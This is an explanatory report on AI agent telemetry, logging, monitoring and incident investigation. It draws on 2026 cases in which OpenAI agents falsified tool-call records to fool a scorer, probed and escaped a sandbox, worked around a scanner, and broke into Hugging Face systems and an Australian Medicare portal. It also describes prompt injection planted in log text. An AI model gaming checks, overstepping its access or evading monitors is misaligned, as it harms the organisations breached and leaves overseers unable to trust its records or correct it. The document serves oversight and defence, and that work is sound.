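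OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises over three visits. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free model access. The agreed scope was seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators could ask for more data but not retrieve it themselves, and they couldn't query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

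They worked from two sets of records. One was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long.

To test completeness, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author of another six. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it because many had gaps or ended early. With one message in 100 unexplained, the share of messages written by those agents is above about 95% with 95% confidence, so the first conclusion is about as strong as a sample of that size can support.

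The test mattered because the earlier records were much worse. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators learned that agents had falsified some of their records only on the third visit, when they had a set selected by a simple search for use of the message board.

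#### What the agents falsified

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool calls that the agent had successfully falsified, so that the transcript shows a command or result that differs from what really happened. Secondary accounts report the 7% figure correctly, but it is the share of transcripts with at least one false entry, not the share of entries that are false. The transcripts come from agents that used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Wijk and colleagues think the true number is somewhat higher, because their automated search missed several cases found in other ways.

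All the cases found were small, obvious tests. The agents wrongly believed a scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained their answers. Whenever they gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool this scorer, not a human. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in it.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident seems to contradict this, stating that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Yet the investigators found false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two reports may be about different properties. If the software recorded a false result exactly as it arrived, and nobody altered the entry afterwards, the entry has integrity but isn't authentic. OpenAI may also have meant a different set of logs. Neither report settles which explanation is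 right, and Wijk and colleagues published without having seen OpenAI's report.

Anyone could post to the board under any name, so the agents couldn't rely on the name to tell who had written a message. On 13 July, one agent posted that it had impersonated another by accident. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published cryptographic keys and signed 429 messages. Signatures can show that two messages came from whoever holds the same key, but not who that is. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signed message without checking the signature.

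#### How long identification took

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run that uses the repository as a message board; the run continues |
| 5 July | A second alert leads them to a compromise of the repository, which OpenAI takes offline and rebuilds |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, without knowing who was behind it |
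| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own agents |

OpenAI therefore took nine days from the first break-in, and four from the public disclosure, to identify its own agents. The alert on 19 July concerned a later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure, not the one on Hugging Face. OpenAI made the connection when its responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of OpenAI's repository in its own investigation. Together, the two organisations could use their separate records to establish what neither had worked out alone.

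#### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out subtler falsification, because successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. They argue that hidden tampering is so far beyond the crude tests they saw that they would expect to find some intermediate attempts, and they found none. This argument is fair for the period they studied, when the agents shared their tools openly on the board. It doesn't extend past 13 July, because they had no transcripts of the agents' later break-in at OpenAI.

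They think it unlikely that agents altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, but they couldn't rule it out. Agents had administrator rights on the cluster that ran the repository by 19 July. It is also unclear why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

The analysis of the record may also be unreliable. No human could read that many transcripts in six days, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, did most of the analysis. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and one agent reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to protect other agents, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

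### Missing telemetry and coverage records

An hour without error events can mean that the agent worked well, that it crashed, that the recorder failed, that the network lost the data, or that nobody installed a recorder for that kind of event. A dashboard that shows only errors looks the same in all of these cases.

Gaps in telemetry are also more likely when something is wrong, because the same fault can stop both the agent and its recorder. Suppose an agent runs for 1,000 hours and has a fault in ten of them. Ordinary network trouble stops the telemetry for 20 healthy hours, and the fault stops it for five of the faulty ones. Five of the 25 hours without telemetry are faulty, which is 20%, compared with 1% of all hours. The hours without telemetry deserve the most attention, but a dashboard of errors shows nothing for them.

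One July transcript ends about 22 seconds after the agent first managed to falsify a tool call, probably because the attempt crashed the agent's environment. On another occasion that month, seven agents stopped within five minutes while several were trying a risky experiment on themselves. No more than four stopped in any other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. Resets of the agents' environments also erased recent activity from the transcripts, so if an agent had triggered a reset to hide something, the reset would have removed the evidence.

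A coverage record makes gaps visible. For each source and period, it lists what should have arrived and what did arrive. This is how one might look for the repository agent on day 15:

| Source | Expected | Received | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | events 2,801 to 3,000 | 200 events | complete |
| Tool server | events 911 to 1,010 | 96 events | four events lost |
| Network gateway | 24 hourly heartbeats | 19 heartbeats | no data from 02:00 to 07:00 |
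| Memory store | no recorder installed | nothing | none |

With this table, the answer to "Did the agent write to its memory on day 15?" is "unknown". A search of the log alone would return no results, which the operator might take as a "no".

The source has to number each event before any filter or network link can drop it, because otherwise a lost event leaves no gap in the sequence. A heartbeat is a message that a recorder sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. The agents on the message board made their own version by sending regular messages, whose sudden end marked the time of a reset.

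Heartbeats show that a recorder is running, but not that it can detect anything. An operator can test detection by triggering a harmless event, such as creating and deleting a dummy branch, and checking that it appears in the log. OpenAI plans to run similar automated probes regularly to test whether its controls work. These tests can't find events on a channel that nobody knows about, and the agents' message board began as such a channel.

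Missing fields can also cause false alarms. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed recorded agent runs through a rule-based monitor. The logs contained no timestamps and hardly any approvals, so the monitor couldn't distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones, and generic rules flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

### Hostile instructions inside the log

Logs contain a lot of text that outsiders can write, including file names, web addresses, error messages and issue titles. This text is harmless to a program that counts deletions, but it can contain an indirect prompt injection if the monitor is a language model. An attacker could open a pull request from a branch whose name claims that the security team has approved every deletion that day. The harness would record the name accurately, and the monitor might treat the claim as true.

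This works against agents that run computer systems. According to Shah and Kathrotia, researchers sent crafted requests to a service so that misleading text ended up in its telemetry. The agents running the service read the text and compromised their own systems. Cleaning the telemetry according to its structure blocked these attacks without hurting normal performance. Attackers can also forge a statement about where data came from. In the replay study mentioned above, one planted line defeated a simple source check in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The harness prevented this by matching each tool result to the call it had issued and ignoring any statement of origin in the result itself.

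Shah and Kathrotia recommend deterministic checks wherever possible, such as comparing hashes or identifiers, because instructions in the text can't affect them. Where only a model can interpret the text, it can extract a few defined facts and leave the decision to a fixed rule. An attacker may still trick the model into extracting the wrong fact, but can't change the rule.

Text can mislead a model even if it contains no instructions to the model. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

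### Recording by the agent, the harness or the network

| Recorder | What it can capture | What it misses | How an agent might corrupt the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | its reasoning, its plans and its account of what it did | whatever it omits or gets wrong | by writing something else |
| The harness | prompts, tool calls and results, memory, compaction | actions that bypass the harness | by falsifying the results that reach the harness, or by breaking into it |
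| The network outside | destinations, times and amounts of traffic | reasoning, memory and the content of encrypted traffic | by going through a permitted service, or by taking over the network's controls |

The agent's own record is the least independent. In July, many agents edited or deleted log files in their own environments. This did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because OpenAI recorded those by another mechanism. Most of the agents understood that the files they could edit were probably not the authoritative logs.

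Harness records are the natural choice for questions about state, because the harness moves text into and out of the model's context. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the harness write a hash-chained entry at every such transfer, including compaction and memory writes, to a store that the agent can't change. They compared this design with simpler logs on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with planted faults.

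| Log | Faults detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| An entry for every transfer | 98.3% | 0% |

They chose faults that match the transfers their own entries describe, so the comparison favors their design. It does show that ordinary traces lack the fields needed to find faults like a lost constraint or a reused approval. The design assumes, though, that nobody has compromised the harness and that the operator doesn't rewrite the store. Attacks that use a channel the harness doesn't log, or that flood the harness with events, remain unsolved. A harness log also handles falsifications like the July ones badly, because the results were already false when they arrived.

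A recorder on the network doesn't depend on what the tools report. If the transcript shows that the agent ran tests while the network shows it uploading a large file, one of the records is wrong or incomplete. However, a network record may not identify which agent acted. In July, agents reached the internet through the internal repository, so their requests to outside services came from the repository's address rather than an individual agent's. Until early July, many workloads had also used the same credential for the repository, so entries under that credential don't identify who acted.

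A recorder can also lose its independence during a run. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including sensor credentials for its security monitoring tool. Axios doesn't report that any agent used them to interfere with the monitoring. But once an agent can read a recorder's credentials, an operator can no longer assume the recorder is independent.

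Organisations affected by an agent's actions have their own logs, which the agent's operator doesn't control. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions during the attack, most of which failed. Hugging Face dates the start of the attack to 9 July, while OpenAI dates the compromise from 11 July, perhaps because Hugging Face also counted the early attempts. Even an independent record has to be interpreted, and Hugging Face complained about how much evidence such agents leave for defenders.

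An agent's own text can be more informative than records kept independently of it. The July agents wrote openly in their reasoning about cheating, and the investigators found no sign that they tried to falsify that reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate in retrospect, knowing what to look for, but it is still a good reason to keep the agent's own text alongside the harness and network records and to compare the three.

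### The cost of keeping everything

Hash-chained entries are small and quick to write. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests, most took 12 to 22 microseconds to write, an entry for a compaction took about 82, and the average size was 524 bytes. At 1,000 steps a day with three entries each, the repository agent would produce about 1.6 megabytes a day. Storing full content takes more space, especially for agents that operate a screen. Archiving the screenshots from a thousand transfers takes hundreds of megabytes or more.

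Sampling saves space but can lose the history of a decision. The approval on day 4, its withdrawal on day 10 and the deletion on day 19 are in three separate traces. If the platform keeps a random tenth of all traces, the chance that all three survive is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Keeping every trace with an error would not help, because none of the three had one. A better policy keeps all events that change memory, permissions or the outside world, and samples the rest. The coverage record should include the sampling rate.

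Full records also create risks. They can contain customers' names, private messages and passwords, and they can be valuable to an attacker. In July, the agents sought stored transcripts of other evaluation runs because these might reveal how the scorer worked.

Redaction, the removal of sensitive parts, reduces these risks but can destroy evidence. It also conflicts with a hash chain. If someone removes a customer's name from an entry after the logger has hashed it, the chain fails verification. The usual solution is to store the text separately, with restricted access, and keep only a pointer to it and its hash in the entry. If a customer asks for deletion, the operator can then delete the text without invalidating the chain. An auditor can still see that a message existed and when, but not what it contained.

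An ordinary hash doesn't hide a short or predictable text. Anyone who has the hash of an email address can hash likely addresses until one matches. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers. These require a secret key to compute, so only someone who has the key can test guesses this way.

Long-lived agents make deletion harder. If the agent saved a note to memory based on a conversation, Shah and Kathrotia want the operator to keep that conversation for as long as the note exists, since otherwise nobody can trace the note to its source. But data-protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it. An operator can resolve some of these conflicts by deleting the note together with the conversation, provided the log shows which other notes the agent derived from it.

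### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and to monitoring of the system's operation by the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

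The article lists specific minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention hash chains, coverage records or independence from the system.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular on data protection, provides otherwise.

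Whether an agent is covered depends on what it is for, not on how long it runs or how much memory it keeps. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes selecting job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, deciding on public benefits, and acting as a safety component in the supply of electricity or water. An agent that screens job applications for months would normally be covered. Systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk are exempt, unless they profile people. The Act also treats AI in products such as machinery and medical devices as high-risk if the product needs an independent safety assessment.

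The repository agent maintains ordinary software, so the Act would not cover it. OpenAI's July evaluations would probably have been exempt too, because the Act excludes most research and testing before a system reaches the market.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Once the duties apply, the six-month minimum for keeping logs may still be too short for an agent with a long memory. If a hiring agent saves a note about how to rank applicants and still uses it a year later, an operator who kept logs for only six months would no longer have the entry showing where the note came from.

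## How operators act on telemetry

Operators use telemetry to stop an action before it happens, pause a run, review it afterwards, and investigate an incident. These uses allow very different delays, so a signal that arrives too late to stop an action may still be useful for a review.

| Use | Delay it allows | Signals that can arrive in time | Example: the deletion of `release-2.3` |
|---|---|---|---|
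| Stopping an action | until the tool runs: usually well under a second, or minutes if the tool waits for a person | permission epochs, tool arguments, probe scores | the harness compares the epochs and refuses the call |
| Pausing a run | until the next harmful step | monitors that read the whole trajectory, cumulative sums | the harness halts the agent after the first of its six deletions |
| Reviewing afterwards | as long as someone can still repair the damage | full transcripts, comparisons of memory snapshots | the maintainer reads Friday's list and restores the branch |
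| Investigating an incident | as long as the records exist | everything stored, including other organisations' logs | an investigator traces the error to the compaction on day 15 |

A delay allows more harm when the agent is faster. At 200 steps a day, the repository agent takes a step about every seven minutes, so a monitor that needs two minutes to read the transcript can usually pause the agent before its next step. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged one action every 12 seconds over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The same monitor would have been about ten actions behind them, and a person who checked once a day would have been about 7,000 behind.

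Acting early means acting on less evidence. Just before a tool call, the harness has only the history and the proposed action, while a later reviewer can also see what the action did.

### Approving actions one at a time

Many controls on agents check one action at a time, blocking whatever the rules forbid and requiring the user's approval for anything sensitive. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how this approach failed with a model built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI was using the model internally, on a limited scale and under monitoring.

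In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to open a pull request on GitHub. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and then opened the pull request. Earlier models had given up at that point.

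In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model worked around the scanner in several steps. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI would have refused to approve the outcome, but no single approval request described it.

The model wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner, but the control that could have stopped the action didn't use this record. In a statement on data retention, OpenAI gives a similar example of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. Without the instruction to stop, that agent's tool calls might look like ordinary work.

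OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and made it easier for users to inspect what a session had done. It also added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it grows. If the monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

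To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were all low severity. It doesn't give the number of situations, the share of actions caught or the false-alarm rate. The replays were also imperfect, because the model doesn't always attempt the same action twice.

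The severity ratings are debatable too. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. Rating this as low severity seems to give the model credit for luck. In another missed case, the model had no good reason to connect to the same user's other machines or to try to connect to other employees' machines, but it did both.

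OpenAI's account mentions no outside check of the monitor or the ratings. The company restored limited access and says it has observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It published that statement on the same day that it linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The statement may not have been meant to cover evaluations, where the attack happened, but the attack is a reminder that circumvention can occur without anyone having noticed it yet.

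### Does better prediction prevent more failures?

The usual argument for intervening early is that many failing runs show signs of trouble before they end. If a monitor detects them, the harness can give the agent a chance to correct itself, so a more accurate monitor should prevent more failures. This argument assumes that the agent can use a correction and that an unnecessary correction does little harm.

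Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this on three agents in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small language model, called a critic, on 7,636 steps from earlier runs to predict whether a run would fail. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.936.

The critic then monitored agents limited to 15 actions per task. When it estimated a failure probability above 60%, the harness intervened, up to three times per run. In some runs, the harness undid the last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. In others, it left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers tried each method with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities corrected for overconfidence, giving four variants.

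The table shows each agent's success rate without interventions and its best result among the four variants. HotPotQA questions require combining several facts, GAIA contains general assistant tasks, and ALFWorld contains simulated household chores.

| Benchmark | Agent | No intervention | Best variant | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | −2.3 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 0 |
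| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | −25.5 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | −4.4 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | −3.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | −30.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | +2.8 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | +1.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | +0.5 |

Picking the best variant favours the intervention, but even the best variant didn't help any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. The largest gain, on ALFWorld, has a p-value of 0.014, just above the 0.0125 threshold that a Bonferroni correction for four variants would set. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as directional evidence only.

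They explain the pattern with a short formula. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d).

In a pilot of 50 ALFWorld tasks with Qwen, p was about 89%, r about 12% and d about 56%. The formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or 4.5 points, and a break-even failure rate of 82%. If the agent had failed only half of its tasks, the same r and d would have lowered its success rate by 22 points. An agent that usually succeeds has more successes to lose, so the same intervention is riskier for it.

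The critic's accuracy matters more than Vasudev and colleagues suggest when they call it a secondary factor. A perfect critic would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed, so d would be 0. The researchers calculated that with perfect prediction, retries would raise success on HotPotQA by 4.0 to 7.7 points. MiniMax would gain 4 points instead of losing 25.5. The gains would still be small, because retries rescue only 11% to 18% of failing runs, and better prediction can't make the agent better at using a correction.

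The real critic was also less useful during runs than its AUROC suggests. On HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded on 51% of tasks when the critic timed the interventions and 49% when the harness intervened at random at the same rate. Almost all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent would have succeeded immediately. The agent often abandoned a correct answer and started searching, which set off further interventions. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend not intervening in the first two steps and running a pilot with and without the intervention before deploying it.

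These numbers probably don't carry over to an agent that runs for weeks, since the first two steps matter far less in a run of thousands. A pilot may also be too small to estimate r. If the repository agent fails 5% of its tasks, 50 tasks will contain only two or three failures. The best of Dubey's repairs rescued a larger share of failures, but Dubey tried them only on episodes that had already failed, so the tests couldn't show whether the repairs would ruin successful runs.

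The benchmarks measure only whether the agent finished its task. A harness that blocks a branch deletion prevents the harm whether or not the agent recovers. The paradox therefore applies mainly to interventions meant to help the agent finish, and much less to a hard stop.

A hard stop must still prevent enough harm to justify the time and delays it causes. The earlier example of rare harm had about 62 false alarms for each true one. If the maintainer spends ten minutes on each, the true alarm has to prevent harm that outweighs about ten hours of her time, plus the delays to the agent. Gao therefore treats the benefit of intervening as a separate question from whether the alarm is well calibrated.

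Vasudev and colleagues also considered letting the agent finish the task twice and keeping the better result. With a perfect judge to choose between the results, this would raise success on HotPotQA by 6.7 to 11.0 points, more than perfectly timed retries would. This method suits tasks that the agent can do in a disposable copy of the environment, but not tasks such as sending a payment, where both attempts would take effect.

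### Rolling back memory

In those experiments, undoing an action also restored the environment. An operator can restore a real agent's memory from a snapshot, but the snapshot doesn't contain the repository, the customers' systems or what people have already read.

Suppose the harness returns the repository agent to its state on day 18, just before it deleted the six branches. Its memory again lists `release-2.3` as an existing branch, but the server no longer has it. The customer's build still fails, and the agent's report is still in the maintainer's inbox. The rollback has made the memory less accurate by removing the agent's record of what it did. The agent may then repeat external actions, as in the duplicate payments described earlier.

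Some outside effects are easier to repair than others. The maintainer can recreate a deleted branch if somebody still has its last commit. Reversing a payment takes a refund, which is a new transaction and may need the recipient's help. Nobody can make people forget information they have read.

For example, OpenAI quickly closed the pull request from its long-running model, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen the method and used it. Six successive record submissions, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, cite the closed pull request. The spread did no harm because the pull request contained a useful training technique, but a leaked password could have spread the same way.

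Before restoring a snapshot, an operator should pause the agent and save its current state as evidence. She can then use the event log to list every outside effect the agent has had since the snapshot, and repair what she can. She should add the remaining effects to the restored memory so that the agent accounts for them when it plans.

A rollback should not restore permissions. If the harness restored the permission epochs along with the memory, going back to day 9 would reset the epoch for release branches from 2 to 1. The maintainer's withdrawn approval would then pass the check.

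### How much people can review

Much of what an agent does is reviewed only afterwards, if at all. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes how AI companies review agents that work on the companies' own research and software. After the agents have acted, a separate model reads the transcripts and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then examine what was flagged and decide how to respond. GovAI calls this offline monitoring because it doesn't intercept actions as they happen.

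People can't read everything instead. At 200 steps a day and 1,000 new tokens a step, the repository agent adds about 150,000 words a day to its record. One person reading 240 words a minute would need more than ten hours to get through them.

Even a good monitor can raise more false alarms than reviewers can clear. Suppose a company runs 500 long-lived agents, which together take 100,000 steps a day, and its monitor flags 0.1% of harmless steps. That makes about 100 false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to review, two reviewers who each spend six hours a day on alarms can clear 72. The other 28 join a queue, which reaches 840 after 30 days. If the reviewers take alarms in order, a new one then waits almost twelve days. A third reviewer would be enough to prevent the queue. Tracking the age of the oldest unread alarm, as well as the number of alarms, helps operators notice when they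 need more reviewers.

As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring. Both test it with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions that a misaligned model might take. GovAI concludes that the published results aren't enough for outsiders to judge how well the monitoring works.

Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many reach a person, and later filters can discard a flagged transcript. For example, suppose that monitors flag 90% of attacks, filters pass half of those to reviewers, and reviewers recognise 80% of the ones they see as serious. The whole process then catches 36% of attacks, while the published figure would be 90%.

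OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees have independently flagged. A poor monitor could also do this. If 100 transcripts contain misbehaviour, and both the employees and the monitor notice only the ten most obvious cases, the monitor flags every transcript the employees flagged but misses the other 90.

GovAI recommends that companies report what share of their models' output they monitor in each type of deployment, what share of synthetic attacks reaches human review, and what share of those the reviewers escalate. It also recommends that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones and that companies report how long they take to detect an attack. Without the detection time, a company could count an attack as caught even if it took three months to find.

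### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that didn't have all the safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

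Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
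| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gets 84 days by counting from 18 June, the American date of the breach.

The longest delay was before OpenAI discovered the breach. The company found it because the Hugging Face attack in July had prompted a review of earlier training and evaluation runs, of which there were billions. None of the accounts cited here explains why no alarm went off in June. The missing safeguards may have contributed, and research into health statistics may have looked like routine work. OpenAI has called on California to require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, which suggests it doesn't think the industry can yet be relied on to do this.

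OpenAI then took at least 29 days to notify the agency. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. OpenAI had earlier given the press the same reason, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

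The extra time didn't produce a complete account. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which, according to IT-Online, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that learns of stolen credentials can replace them, so this was one of the most urgent facts to get right. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to notify organisations even when it has only partial information.

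The last delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which also receives hoaxes. Staff checked it once a day and read the email after about 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without the email, so the portal's own monitoring was apparently no substitute for OpenAI's.

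A later case suggests that OpenAI now notifies organisations faster but still detects old incidents slowly. On 29 September it discovered that its agents had accessed non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government website in June, at least 91 days earlier. It informed the state after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting.

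Finding events in stored records can take months, even for a company with large computing resources. OpenAI has about 50 petabytes of records to search. It is using AI models for the search, which occupy around 7,000 processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. It has notified more than 100 organisations so far and expects to find more cases.

### Access for outside investigators

METR, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. METR also wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly, according to The Decoder. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

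METR asks for access to several kinds of evidence because each helps investigators answer different questions. Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents ran, let investigators reconstruct what happened. If they can also run the models involved, they can test whether the behaviour recurs and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Staff can explain which safeguards were active. Investigators can search the training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred during training and may have been rewarded. In the most thorough investigations, they would retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

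The main argument for outside access is that, without it, a company chooses the evidence about its own failure. Even a company acting in good faith can mislead investigators, because its selection may miss most of the evidence, as OpenAI's first selection did in the Hugging Face case. Services Australia was in a weaker position because it depended on OpenAI's account of what the agent had taken, and that account changed.

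Full transcripts can contain personal data, working passwords and trade secrets, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts. Investigators could do some of the work on the company's premises, as they did in the Hugging Face case, although the company then controls what they can retrieve.

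The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome it. Mandatory reporting wouldn't by itself give outsiders access to the records or ensure that they still exist. Cloudflare's paid plan, for example, deletes events after seven days. On a platform with that limit, the log of a breach like the one in June would have disappeared more than six weeks before anyone looked for it.
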